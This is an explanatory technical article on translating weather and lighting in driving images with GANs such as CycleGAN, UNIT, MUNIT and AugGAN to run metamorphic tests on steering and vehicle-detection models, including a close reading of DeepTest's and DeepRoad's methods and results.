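# Changing the weather and lighting in driving images with GANs to test driving models

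## Why test driving models on translated images instead of real bad weather?

A self-driving car relies on neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to turn camera images into driving decisions. Since 2018, software testers have checked these networks on photographs in which another neural network has changed the weather or light. For example, a sunny road is made snowy, and the tester checks whether the driving network's output changes. The original photograph is called the source image, and the altered version is called the translated image.

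Labelled photographs of real bad weather were scarce. Even with plenty of them, a tester could not have determined how the weather changed the model's output in each frame.

### Steering models, object detectors and the Udacity data

A steering model takes one camera image, or a short sequence of them, and outputs the angle at which to turn the wheels. Of the three public models that Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested, Epoch uses a single image, Rambo uses the differences between three consecutive images, and Chauffeur uses features of the last 100. The steering angles in their data go up to 25 degrees to either side, and the models express them on a scale from −1 to 1. An object detector takes the same kind of image but outputs rectangles around things on the road, each with a category such as "car".

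Steering and detection models both learn from labelled images. For steering, the label is the human driver's steering angle when the camera took the picture, which comes from the car's log. For detection, somebody has to draw boxes around the objects. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset with boxes for ten categories of object in one frame from each of 100,000 driving videos.

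Much of the steering research relies on one public source, a self-driving-car project that the online school Udacity (2016) opened to outside contributors and has since archived. Its dataset pairs road images with the steering angle at that moment. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) describes an accompanying challenge in which entrants had to predict the angle from the images alone. Some of the resulting models are public, so testers could use them without a car company's cooperation. The weather in the data is mild. Udacity listed two early recordings as sunny and overcast, and *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which brought translated weather into steering tests, classed all 54,631 of its Udacity frames as sunshine. Good results on such data don't show whether a model can steer in snow.

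### Why real bad weather was not enough

Tian and colleagues argued mainly that collecting and labeling test data by hand for each driving condition becomes prohibitively expensive as the conditions multiply. Yu and colleagues also found it very difficult to cover a broad range of times and places, so they used uploads from tens of thousands of drivers. This gave them about as many night videos as day videos and a large share of rain and snow. Their dataset has eased the shortage for object detection, and developers can now measure the effect of darkness on real images. A detector trained on daytime images did clearly worse on the rest. The dataset helps less with steering models because its GPS and motion-sensor records show the car's path, which is not quite the wheel angle that those models predict.

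Even with more photographs of bad weather, testers would struggle to isolate its effect. A snowy drive and a sunny drive down the same road also differ in other ways, such as the traffic and the car's position in its lane. If the model's steering angle differs between two such frames, the tester cannot attribute the difference to the weather. Translation is meant to change only the weather and keep the road, traffic and camera position fixed. The early papers emphasize the scarcity of bad-weather photographs, but the need for a controlled comparison is arguably a stronger reason to use translation, and it remains however many snowy photographs people collect.

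### The test oracle problem and metamorphic relations

A test needs a way to tell right output from wrong, which software engineers call a test oracle. Often no usable oracle exists. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can confirm by inspection that the path is the shortest. The problem is severe for programs that learn from data. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) cites Davis and Weyuker's remark that anyone who already had the right answer would not bother to write the program. The problem is milder for steering, because the log shows what one driver did. But another driver could have held a slightly different angle just as safely, and no log exists for the same moment in a snowstorm.

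Chen and colleagues proposed checking a program's answers against each other. Suppose a program reports that the shortest path from x to y has length p, in a network whose links run both ways. The tester can then ask for the shortest path from y to x, which must also have length p. The tester can also pick a point on the reported path and ask for the shortest distances from x to that point and from that point to y, which must add up to p. Neither check requires knowing the true value of p. A rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way is called a metamorphic relation.

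Zhang and colleagues explain the idea with the sine function. Since sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every x, a tester who has run a sine program on 0.5π and got 1 can run it on −0.5π and expect −1. In general, let f_I be the change to the input and f_O the change that should follow in the output. A correct program p then satisfies, for every input i,

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)).

For the sine, f_I and f_O both flip the sign. For driving, f_I changes the weather in the image and f_O leaves the steering angle unchanged, because the angle should be nearly the same on the same road in different weather. If M is the steering model, τ is the translation and i is an image, the relation is M(τ(i)) ≈ M(i).

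If a program breaks the sine rule, at least one of its two outputs is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the rule alone. If the program obeys the rule, the tester learns little, because a program that returns 0 for every input also obeys it. Similarly, a steering model that always steers straight ahead would pass every weather test. The driving relation is also less certain than the sine rule, which is a theorem. It rests on a judgement that a car should steer the same way in snow, and it applies only if the translated image still shows the same road.

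### DeepTest and its filters

Tian and colleagues' tool DeepTest used metamorphic relations to test steering models. It changed the brightness and contrast of Udacity images, shifted, stretched, rotated and blurred them, and added fog and rain with combinations of Adobe Photoshop filters.

Demanding exactly the same angle after each change would have raised many false alarms, while a loose rule would have let real errors through. Their compromise ties the tolerance to how accurate the model already is. For source image i, let θ̂_i be the human driver's angle and θ_ti the angle that the model predicts for the altered image. The model passes if

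(θ̂_i − θ_ti)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig.

Here MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the unaltered images, the average squared gap between its predictions and the human angles, and λ is a number the tester chooses. The rule compares the new prediction with the human label, not with the model's own first prediction. It therefore needs labels, and a model that was already far off on the source image can fail even if the fog made no difference.

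The number of errors DeepTest reported depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1, it reported 9,018 errors in fog and 6,133 in rain across the three models. At λ = 5 the counts were 4,448 and 741, and at λ = 10 they were 2,801 and 63. Even λ = 5 is lenient. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, so if that figure refers to the scale from −1 to 1, a prediction can differ from the driver's angle by about 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees, without counting as an error (Tian and colleagues do not make this conversion). Rambo alone produced 4,112 of the 4,448 errors in fog at λ = 5.

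Tian and colleagues recognized that changes such as rotation might alter the correct steering angle, so they discarded settings that raised a model's average error too much. They did not screen fog and rain this way because they assumed that neither changes the correct angle. They checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 of 6,339 to be false alarms, but acknowledged that such a check is subjective. Retraining the Epoch model on some of the altered images cut its mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on other rainy ones. The same filters produced both sets of images, so the model may have improved only by learning the filters' effects.

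### From filters to generative networks

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's images were unrealistic. Its fog looked to them like a dimmed photograph with smoke mixed in, whereas the density of real fog varies with depth. Its rain was a group of lines drawn over the image, but real rain wets the windscreen and blurs the view. DeepTest could not produce snow, because snow changes the texture of the road and the trees beside it, which no simple filter can do. When a model errs on an unrealistic image, nobody can tell whether the model or the test is at fault. Tian and colleagues had already acknowledged that DeepTest's rain and fog might not exactly match real conditions, and suggested better image processing as a remedy.

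The better image processing was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates whether each image it receives is a real photograph or came from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to make these estimates more accurate and the generator to make images that the discriminator misjudges more often. Over many rounds, the generator's images can come to resemble photographs. Programmers don't have to specify what snow looks like, because the GAN learns this from real snowy photographs. For weather translation, the generator starts from a source image instead of random numbers. Training then needs further constraints, because an image can pass for a snowy photograph without showing the original road.

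Zhang and colleagues used a network of this family to turn sunny Udacity frames into snowy and rainy ones, and reported thousands of inconsistent predictions from three public steering models. Slightly earlier, at the ASP-DAC conference in January 2018, Yu and Li had presented a way to use GANs in validating driving systems. Their paper, *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Efficient Validation*, uses a GAN design called CycleGAN to make "corner cases", images of rare conditions.

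Yu and Li wanted to estimate how often a stop-sign detector fails on images that imitate a camera at high temperature. Their slides mention rain, fog and night as motivation, but the experiment concerned heat. On a reference set of 164,000 such images from a physical model, the detector raised false alarms at a rate of 5.51 in 10,000. On a set of only 2,000 of these images, the rate was zero. Adding 162,000 CycleGAN images to the 2,000 gave an estimate of 3.72 in 10,000, about a third too low but far more useful than zero. DeepRoad introduced the use of a GAN to change the weather in each source image and then compare a model's outputs on the original and translated versions.

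GANs are no longer the most common generative models in this field. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Of these, 33 use large language models (the text generators behind ChatGPT), 28 use diffusion models (which make images by removing noise step by step), and 16 use GANs. None of the studies from before 2023 used language or diffusion models. Most of the 91 generate new traffic situations, such as a car cutting in. The survey places DeepRoad and the work of Yu and Li in a much smaller group that changes the conditions of an existing scene but keeps its structure. Diffusion models are now used in that group too. GANs still have some appeal because they can need less computing power to run. In one approach from the survey, Baresi and colleagues train a small CycleGAN-based model to imitate a larger diffusion model.

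### Realism, label preservation and validity

Whichever network produces the translated images, a tester has to consider their realism, label preservation and validity. Realism is how closely a translated image resembles a photograph taken in the target condition. Label preservation means that the correct output for the source image is still correct for the translated image. Validity requires that the image keep its label and also be an input that the model's makers intend it to handle. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define validity less strictly, requiring only that a person can confidently give the input some label from the task's domain. They treat whether that label is still the original one as a separate matter. They also point out that an altered picture of a dog can look completely unrealistic and still be recognisable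 as an animal.

Road images come apart in the same way. Suppose a network turns a sunny left-hand bend into a snow scene that anyone would take for a photograph, but the snow has buried the bend and the road now seems to run straight on. The image is realistic, yet it has lost its label, because the angle that suited the bend would take the car off the road in the picture. It is therefore not valid either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a GAN may drop trees or cars from the scene. Suppose instead that the network leaves the road intact and fills the sky and verges with coloured static. The right angle has not changed, so the label survives, but the image is unrealistic and no working camera would deliver it. A flat grey veil of fog, on the other hand, can be valid without being realistic. A driver would recognise a foggy road and steer as before, even though real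 fog does not look like that. (Validity without label preservation is impossible under the definition above.)

Automatic checks tend to catch only some of this. Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on three image-classification tasks. The automated validators accepted 84% of the generated images, but the images did not always keep their original labels, and the validators agreed with human assessors 78% of the time. These validators use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and flag images that it rebuilds poorly as unlike the training data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human participants instead, with two people judging each image, because such tools do not check whether an image keeps its label.

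Weather testing involves a difficulty that doesn't arise in classifying digits or animals. An autoencoder trained only on sunny roads would tend to reject a real photo of snow, even though snow is what the tester wants to imitate. Whether snow is a valid input for a steering model depends on where and when its makers intend the car to drive, which can't be determined from the training images.

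## How does an unpaired network turn a sunny image into a rainy, snowy or night one?

Unpaired translation means learning to convert images between two domains, such as sunny and snowy roads, without photographs of the same scene in both. Training on thousands of such pairs would be the simplest way to teach a network to add snow, but they hardly exist for road traffic because the cars have moved on by the time it snows. Developers do have separate sets of sunny and snowy photographs taken on different roads, and the network learns from those.

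An ordinary GAN is not enough because its discriminator does not check whether the output still shows the source road. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) point out in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* that infinitely many mappings produce the right overall mix of snowy images, but they need not match each output sensibly to its source. Training on the adversarial loss alone also often led to mode collapse, where every source image produces the same output. CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT each add constraints that tie the output to its source.

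### CycleGAN: there and back again

CycleGAN, the network of Zhu and colleagues, has two generators and two discriminators. Generator G turns sunny images into snowy ones, and generator F turns snowy images into sunny ones. Discriminator D_Y returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a snowy image is real. D_X does the same for sunny images. Let x be a sunny image, y a snowy one, and E the average over a domain. The adversarial loss for G is then

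L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))].

Training adjusts D_Y to raise this quantity and G to lower it. G affects only the second term, which is larger when D_Y classifies G's outputs as artificial. F has a matching loss with D_X.

The second ingredient is the cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc(G, F) = E_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁].

The bars stand for the absolute difference between two images, added up over all pixels. The first term punishes the generators if a sunny image that G makes snowy and F makes sunny again does not come back as it was. The second term does the same for snowy images. The full loss is

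L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ · L_cyc(G, F),

with λ = 10 in all the experiments. (In practice, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.)

CycleGAN was also trained with parts of its loss removed. One task was to turn street photographs into maps that label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The network labelled 58% of the pixels correctly with the full loss, but only 10% with the cycle loss alone. With the adversarial loss alone it scored 53%, but it had collapsed and produced the same map for every photograph. That score was probably high because street scenes have similar layouts. A network can therefore score well on average without preserving the individual scene.

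CycleGAN is well suited to changing the weather in images. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 1,273 summer and 854 winter photographs of Yosemite, and report that it often succeeds when only colour and texture have to change. It had little success with changes of shape, and when they tried to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the picture.

### UNIT: one code for both kinds of weather

Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, assume that a sunny and a snowy photograph of one scene are two renderings of the same underlying description, such as "car in front, trees in back". In their network, UNIT, this description is a latent code z, an array of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. Call the sunny domain 1 and the snowy domain 2. Encoder E₁ computes a code from a sunny image and E₂ from a snowy one, while generators G₁ and G₂ draw a sunny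 or a snowy image from a code. To translate a sunny image x₁, UNIT encodes it with the sunny encoder and draws it with the snowy generator:

x₁→₂ = G₂(E₁(x₁)).

DeepRoad used UNIT to make its snowy and rainy test images.

The translation works only if both domains use the code in the same way, and Liu and colleagues encourage this with three kinds of loss. The first comes from the variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that adds random noise to the code before it rebuilds the image. For sunny images the loss is

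L_VAE1 = λ₁ · KL(q₁(z₁|x₁) ‖ p(z)) − λ₂ · E[log p_G1(x₁|z₁)].

Here q₁(z₁|x₁) is the distribution of noisy codes around the encoder's output, and p(z) is a normal distribution with mean zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The KL term penalizes codes far from zero, which keeps sunny and snowy codes in the same region. The other term penalizes differences between x₁ and the image that G₁ rebuilds from the code. With the distribution that Liu and colleagues chose, this term amounts to the absolute pixel difference.

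The adversarial loss for snowy output resembles CycleGAN's:

L_GAN2 = λ₀ · E[log D₂(x₂)] + λ₀ · E[log(1 − D₂(G₂(z₁)))].

It punishes translated images that the discriminator D₂ can tell from real snowy photographs. The third loss sends a sunny image to the snowy domain and back:

L_CC1 = λ₃ · KL(q₁(z₁|x₁) ‖ p(z)) + λ₃ · KL(q₂(z₂|x₁→₂) ‖ p(z)) − λ₄ · E[log p_G1(x₁|z₂)].

Its last term penalises failure to restore the source image after a round trip, and its KL terms again penalise codes that stray from the prior, on the way out and on the way back. Each loss has a counterpart for the opposite domain, and training minimises the sum of all six while the discriminators are trained to maximise it. The default weights were λ₀ = 10, λ₁ = λ₃ = 0.1 and λ₂ = λ₄ = 100, so accurate reconstruction is weighted far more heavily than keeping the codes close to the prior.

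UNIT's encoders also share the weights of their last layer, and its generators share the weights of their first. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this sharing by translating satellite images into maps and comparing the results with the true maps. UNIT got 60.0% of pixels close to the right colour with both the shared weights and the cycle loss, 56.9% without the shared weights (which turns UNIT into CycleGAN), and 56.8% without the cycle loss. Each constraint seems to help a little when the other is present.

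UNIT gives essentially one snowy version of each sunny image. Its output depends only on the sunny image and the random noise in the code, so no separate input controls the amount of snow. The noise adds little variety because the VAE loss trains the generators to produce the same image despite it. CycleGAN has the same limitation because G is a fixed function of the source image. But a sunny road could look many different ways in winter, and a tester who sees only one version may miss the one that makes a steering model fail.

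### MUNIT: separate codes for scene and weather

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, removed this limitation by splitting the code in two. In their network, MUNIT, the content code c holds what both domains have in common, roughly the spatial structure of the scene. The style code s holds how the scene looks in one particular domain. Each domain has a content encoder Eᶜ, a style encoder Eˢ and a generator G. To make a sunny image snowy, MUNIT extracts its content code c₁ = E₁ᶜ(x₁), discards its sunny style and draws a snowy style code s₂ at random:

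x₁→₂ = G₂(c₁, s₂), with s₂ ~ N(0, I).

The style code has eight numbers, and N(0, I) means each comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A new draw gives the same road a different winter appearance. A user can also take the style code from a real snowy photograph to give the source image the same weather. TACTIC, a later testing tool, searches these codes for weather in which a driving model makes mistakes.

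Three reconstruction losses keep the codes meaningful:

L_x1 = E[‖G₁(E₁ᶜ(x₁), E₁ˢ(x₁)) − x₁‖₁]

L_c1 = E[‖E₂ᶜ(G₂(c₁, s₂)) − c₁‖₁]

L_s2 = E[‖E₂ˢ(G₂(c₁, s₂)) − s₂‖₁]

The first punishes the network if it cannot rebuild a sunny image from its own two codes. The second punishes a translated image from which the snowy encoder cannot recover the original content, and the third punishes one from which it cannot recover the style that went in. Without the third loss, the generator could ignore s₂ and draw the same snow every time. An adversarial loss, as before, punishes output that does not look like a photograph from the target domain. Counting both directions, the total is

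L = L_GAN1 + L_GAN2 + 10(L_x1 + L_x2) + (L_c1 + L_c2) + (L_s1 + L_s2).

This sum leaves out CycleGAN's loss because a strict cycle loss rules out variety, as Huang and colleagues prove. Suppose a sunny image x could become either of two snowy images, y′ and y″. The cycle loss requires both to turn back into x. It also requires y′ to come back as y′ after being made sunny and then snowy again. But y′ becomes x, and x sometimes becomes y″, so the requirement can hold only if y′ and y″ are the same image. MUNIT's losses imply a weaker rule, that an image should come back unchanged from the round trip if the network is also given the image's original style code.

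Huang and colleagues measured variety as the average perceptual distance between outputs from the same source image, when turning outline drawings into photographs of shoes. UNIT scored 0.011 and CycleGAN 0.010, compared with 0.109 for MUNIT and 0.293 for real photographs. Without the style loss, MUNIT's score fell to 0.070. For street scenes, Huang and colleagues showed only examples, including winter images with different amounts of snow made from one summer image.

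The design also limits what the style code can do. The style encoder averages over the whole image before computing the code's eight numbers, and the generator uses them to rescale and shift each of its internal feature maps uniformly. This suggests that the code is better suited to controlling how white a road looks than where the road goes, though Huang and colleagues do not say this.

### A network that swaps left and right bends

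Suppose the sunny and snowy images all show bends in the road, with half of each set bending left and half bending right. A faithful network turns each sunny bend into a snowy bend in the same direction. A second network makes equally good snow but reverses the direction of every bend.

| Source image | Faithful network | Swapping network | Swapping network, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny left bend | Snowy left bend | Snowy right bend | Sunny left bend |
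| Sunny right bend | Snowy right bend | Snowy left bend | Sunny right bend |

Both networks produce half left and half right bends, like the real snowy photographs. If the snow is flawless, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every image, and the adversarial loss is log ½ + log ½ ≈ −1.39 for both networks. The cycle loss is zero for both, because the second swap undoes the first. CycleGAN's losses therefore don't favor the faithful network.

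The difference matters a lot in a steering test. If the driver steered 10 degrees to the left in the source image, the correct angle for the swapped image is about 10 degrees to the right. A good steering model would give both angles, and the tester would record an inconsistency of 20 degrees, while a model that ignored the bend would pass because it would steer the same way in both images.

UNIT and MUNIT have the same gap in the losses given so far. Take a faithful network, mirror every image that enters the snowy encoder, and mirror every image that leaves the snowy generator. All reconstructions come out as before, since two mirrorings cancel. The discriminator notices nothing as long as left and right are equally common. MUNIT's training procedure even ensures that they are, because Huang and colleagues mirror training images at random. (The three papers do not discuss this example.)

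Swaps are nevertheless unlikely, partly because of the architecture. CycleGAN's generators consist mainly of small filters that combine neighbouring pixels. A rough count from the published layer sizes suggests that an output pixel can draw detail from at most about 85 pixels away, in images 256 pixels wide. The network therefore cannot mirror a whole image, though it could still swap a distant bend within about 40 pixels of the centre line. The generators also contain residual blocks, which add corrections to their input, so leaving the layout alone is easier than rearranging it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their architecture explains the failure with dogs and cats, and the same bias towards keeping the layout protects the shape of a road.

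UNIT's shared weights add another obstacle. The layers next to the latent code process sunny and snowy scenes identically, so the unshared layers nearer the pixels would have to make the swap. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sharing weights does not by itself guarantee that a code means the same thing in both domains.

Some optional losses discourage a swap more directly. For street scenes, MUNIT's training includes a perceptual loss, which compares the source and translated images using an image classifier's internal features, with much of the domain information removed. A reversed bend should raise this loss because the features would no longer line up. CycleGAN has an optional identity loss, ‖G(y) − y‖₁, which penalizes G for altering an image that is already snowy. Zhu and colleagues introduced it because their network often turned daytime paintings into photographs taken at sunset,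 which the other losses may permit. The identity loss also makes swapping harder, since G would have to reverse bends in sunny images but leave those in snowy images alone.

CycleGAN has made errors of this kind. When it turned photographs into label maps, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. Zhu and colleagues think resolving this ambiguity may require some labelled data.

### Invented features and hidden information

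The bend example assumed that both domains have the same content. If 70% of the sunny bends but only 30% of the snowy ones went left, the swapping network would match the snowy domain better than the faithful one, so the adversarial loss would favour it.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, demonstrated this kind of distortion on brain scans. They trained CycleGANs to convert one type of MRI image into another. Half of the source images always showed a tumour, while the share in the target domain rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then used a separate classifier, about 80% accurate, to detect tumours in translations of 300 unseen scans. The larger the share of target images with tumours, the more often the classifier found one in the translated images. At the extremes, CycleGAN removed tumours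 from images of sick patients and added them to images of healthy ones. Networks trained on paired images changed the diagnosis less, and a network trained only on pixel differences, without a discriminator, was the most stable.

Driving data could easily have the same imbalance. Liu and colleagues trained UNIT on 86,165 sunny or daytime images, 28,915 rainy ones, 36,280 night ones and 6,044 snowy ones, taken from videos of different days and cities. If the snowy videos show fewer cyclists than the sunny ones, the discriminator can treat a cyclist as a sign of an artificial image, and the generator can lower its loss by erasing cyclists. This is an inference from the scans, and Liu and colleagues do not report it.

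Cohen and colleagues warn against letting doctors interpret such images, but not against using them as extra training data. A weather test is arguably closer to a doctor's interpretation, because each reported inconsistency depends on one particular image keeping its correct label, while training can tolerate some wrong labels.

The cycle loss may not prevent the network from erasing a cyclist from the snowy image, because that image can invisibly carry the information F needs to restore the cyclist. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. CycleGAN's map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the photograph it rebuilt from that map had every dot in the right position.

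When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared in the seemingly uniform grey area. They then added random noise to the map before the network converted it back into a photograph. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too weak to notice, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied over larger areas had little effect, so most of the information about the source must be in the fine pattern.

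A map leaves out roof colours and individual trees, but the cycle loss penalises the network if it can't restore them, and a hidden pattern in the map satisfies both requirements. Snow creates a similar conflict because it should cover the lane markings, yet the network has to restore them when it converts the image back to a sunny one. A low cycle loss therefore doesn't show that the markings, or a cyclist, are still visible to a driver.

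The hidden pattern might also disturb the steering model directly. Chu and colleagues compare it to an adversarial example, an input with tiny changes that make a neural network err. They tested only CycleGAN's own return generator, which the pattern affected. A tester could easily check for this by compressing or slightly blurring the translated image and seeing whether the inconsistency remains.

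### AugGAN and objects lost at night

Night is harder than most weather because whole vehicles can disappear in the dark. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2018), a different team from MUNIT's, found that CycleGAN and UNIT often matched the style of night images but corrupted the objects in them. Their network, AugGAN, translates the source image and also predicts its segmentation mask, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. A "parsing network" predicts the mask from the same encoded features used for the translation. An additional loss penalizes errors in the mask, so the encoder has to retain the outlines of objects.

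The generator can still leave out a car that is present in the features, so AugGAN ties the generator to the parsing network. The two networks share the weights of their first six blocks, and a further loss encourages the next two layers to stay similar. Huang and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on translated images from several variants and tested it on synthetic night scenes. Its average precision (out of 100) was 39.9 when the generator and parsing network shared only the encoder, 57.2 when their later layers were also identical, and 68.7 when those layers were only similar.

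In a more realistic trial, networks that had learned day and night from scenes in the video game GTA translated daytime photographs from the KITTI driving dataset. A detector called Faster R-CNN was trained on the translated images and tested on 9,366 real night images. It scored 79.3 with AugGAN's images, 72.0 with CycleGAN's and 64.0 with UNIT's. When the daytime photographs came from roughly the same places as the night images, the three networks' images gave about the same scores, at 86.1, 86.2 and 85.9 respectively. These scores measure how useful the images are for training, so they are only indirect evidence that translation preserved any particular car.

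Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Based Day-to-Night Image Style Transfer for Nighttime Vehicle Detection*, extended the method to also predict a mask from the translated image and compare it with the source image's mask. This matters for label preservation because a car that disappears from the night image now raises the loss directly. A swapped bend would too if the masks mark the road, although Lin and colleagues do not consider that case. In their survey, 47 people rated how well each network preserved objects, and AugGAN scored higher than CycleGAN and UNIT.

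The extended version needs segmentation masks in both domains, so the team trained it on computer-generated scenes, where masks require no manual annotation. It also produces only one night version of each source image. According to *Image-to-Image Translation-based Data Augmentation for Robust EV Charging Inlet Detection* (2021), a later Multimodal AugGAN adds a small latent vector to vary the output, much as MUNIT does.

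Other researchers preserved only the objects they wanted to detect. In *Automated Augmentation with Reinforcement Learning and GANs* (2019), CycleGAN made traffic signs too dark in its night images, which limited the images' value for training a sign detector, so the paper used a variant that preserves the content of the box around each sign. Newer diffusion models face the same problem. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) uses one to turn day into night, and requires the translation to preserve the objects and their positions as well as match the look of real night images.

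### Flicker between frames

None of the losses above compares the translation of one video frame with that of the next, so a network can put a patch of snow on the verge in one frame and leave it out of the next without any penalty. Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) note in *Yes, we GAN*, a survey of GANs for autonomous driving, that translating video frame by frame gives incoherent results over time.

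CycleGAN in its basic form draws no random numbers during translation, but it can still produce this flicker because a small shift in the camera's view can make it switch from one rendering to another. MUNIT would change the weather itself from frame to frame if it drew a new style code each time. A tester can avoid that by using one style code for the whole video, though the content code will still vary as the car moves.

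Flicker matters little for a steering model such as Epoch, which takes a single image as input. Rambo and Chauffeur use several frames, so they may respond to snow that appears and vanishes as if it were movement. An inconsistency in their steering could then come from the flicker instead of the weather. Uřičář and colleagues describe one remedy, a video GAN whose adversarial loss covers time as well as space. It has produced street scenes up to 30 seconds long.

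## What did DeepRoad find when it changed the weather in steering tests?

Zhang and colleagues reported thousands of inconsistencies, spread very unevenly across their three steering models. At the strictest setting, one model, Autumn, produced 72% of them, and the pattern of its counts suggests that weather may not have been the main cause.

### The images

The source images came from two Udacity recordings of 15,212 and 5,614 frames, which Zhang and colleagues describe as highway driving with obvious changes in light and road conditions. Udacity's camera took 20 frames a second, so the two recordings total about 17 minutes.

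The longer one is probably the sunny recording that Heyse and Bouton (2016) used in a course project, *End-to-end Driving Controls Predictions from Images*. Theirs lasted 12 minutes 40 seconds (15,200 frames), and the length is the only evidence for the match. If the two are the same, the recording is not all open highway, since it includes stops at red lights and turns onto other roads. Heyse and Bouton removed those parts and kept 12,200 frames.

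For the bad weather, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of heavy snow (28 minutes 55 seconds) and 1,000 from a video of hard rain (just over 69 minutes). To get more variety, they considered only videos longer than 20 minutes and skipped consecutive frames that looked alike. They also removed rain frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen, because the wipers could have spoiled the translated images. They cropped and resized all images to 320×240 pixels.

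In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report the same counts and give the titles of the videos. The snow video is "Driving on snow greenville, nc 1-4-2018 at 7:00am" and the rain video is "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr". (ASMR recordings are meant to relax people with soft sounds.) So UNIT learned each kind of weather from one video, whereas its developers had used thousands of images from several days and cities.

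This is a weakness because the network can pick up differences that have nothing to do with the weather, as with the brain scans. The sun has not yet risen in Greenville at 7 a.m. in early January, so the snow video probably starts in twilight. Zhang and colleagues note that one of their snowy images has a fairly dark sky and that the network successfully rendered the light in front of the car. They don't connect this with the time of the recording, but UNIT may have learned dawn and headlights along with snow. A steering model that fails on such an image might be reacting to the darkness.

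### The three models and the error bound

Zhang and colleagues chose Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman because anyone could download the trained models and run them.

Autumn first computes the optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved between frames. A convolutional network, which detects patterns in small patches of its input, then turns the flow into a steering angle. Chauffeur also has a convolutional network, but passes its features to a recurrent network, which carries information forward through time. It uses 100 frames, covering five seconds of driving. Rwightman's design is not public, but DeepRoad needs only a model's outputs to test it.

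The test counts the frames for which a model's two predictions differ by more than an error bound ε:

IB(M, I) = Σ f(|M(i) − M(τ(i))| > ε), summed over all images i in I.

IB stands for inconsistent behaviours and I is the set of source images. As before, M is the steering model and τ the translation. The function f returns 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a model steers 4° to the left on a sunny image and 9° to the right on its snowy version. The two angles are 13° apart, so the pair adds 1 to the count at an error bound of 10° and nothing at 20°, 30° or 40°.

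DeepRoad measures how far a steering prediction deviates from the model's own prediction for the sunny image, and it uses the same error bound for every model. *DeepTest* (2017) measures deviation from the driver's steering angle and scales its tolerance to the model's accuracy. In the earlier version of the DeepRoad paper, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present their bound as similar to DeepTest's tolerance.

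DeepRoad also doesn't search for weather that causes errors. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) criticises it for this, and instead generates fog designed to push the predicted steering angle away from the correct one, by nearly 1 radian (about 57°) on average. But DeepRoad's approach is better suited to measuring how often a model fails, because fog chosen to cause errors would exaggerate the rate.

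### The counts

The counts below are from Zhang and colleagues, who give no percentages. The percentages in brackets are each count divided by 20,826, the number of frames in the two recordings.

| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 (55.9%) | 11,602 (55.7%) | 11,388 (54.7%) | 10,239 (49.2%) |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 (23.2%) | 2,105 (10.1%) | 1,093 (5.2%) | 653 (3.1%) |
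| Snow | Rwightman | 334 (1.6%) | 115 (0.6%) | 45 (0.2%) | 14 (0.1%) |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 (25.3%) | 5,279 (25.3%) | 5,279 (25.3%) | 5,279 (25.3%) |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 (3.4%) | 175 (0.8%) | 94 (0.5%) | 71 (0.3%) |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 (3.1%) | 92 (0.4%) | 23 (0.1%) | 0 (0%) |

The denominator is inferred from Zhang and colleagues' statement that they translated the whole sunny dataset and from the earlier version, which lists only these two recordings. Autumn's snow count is too large to have come from the shorter recording alone, but all the rain counts would fit within its 5,614 frames. If the rain test used only that recording, Autumn would have failed on 94% of the frames, Chauffeur on 12.6% and Rwightman on 11.7% at the 10° bound, and the rain and snow counts would not be directly comparable.

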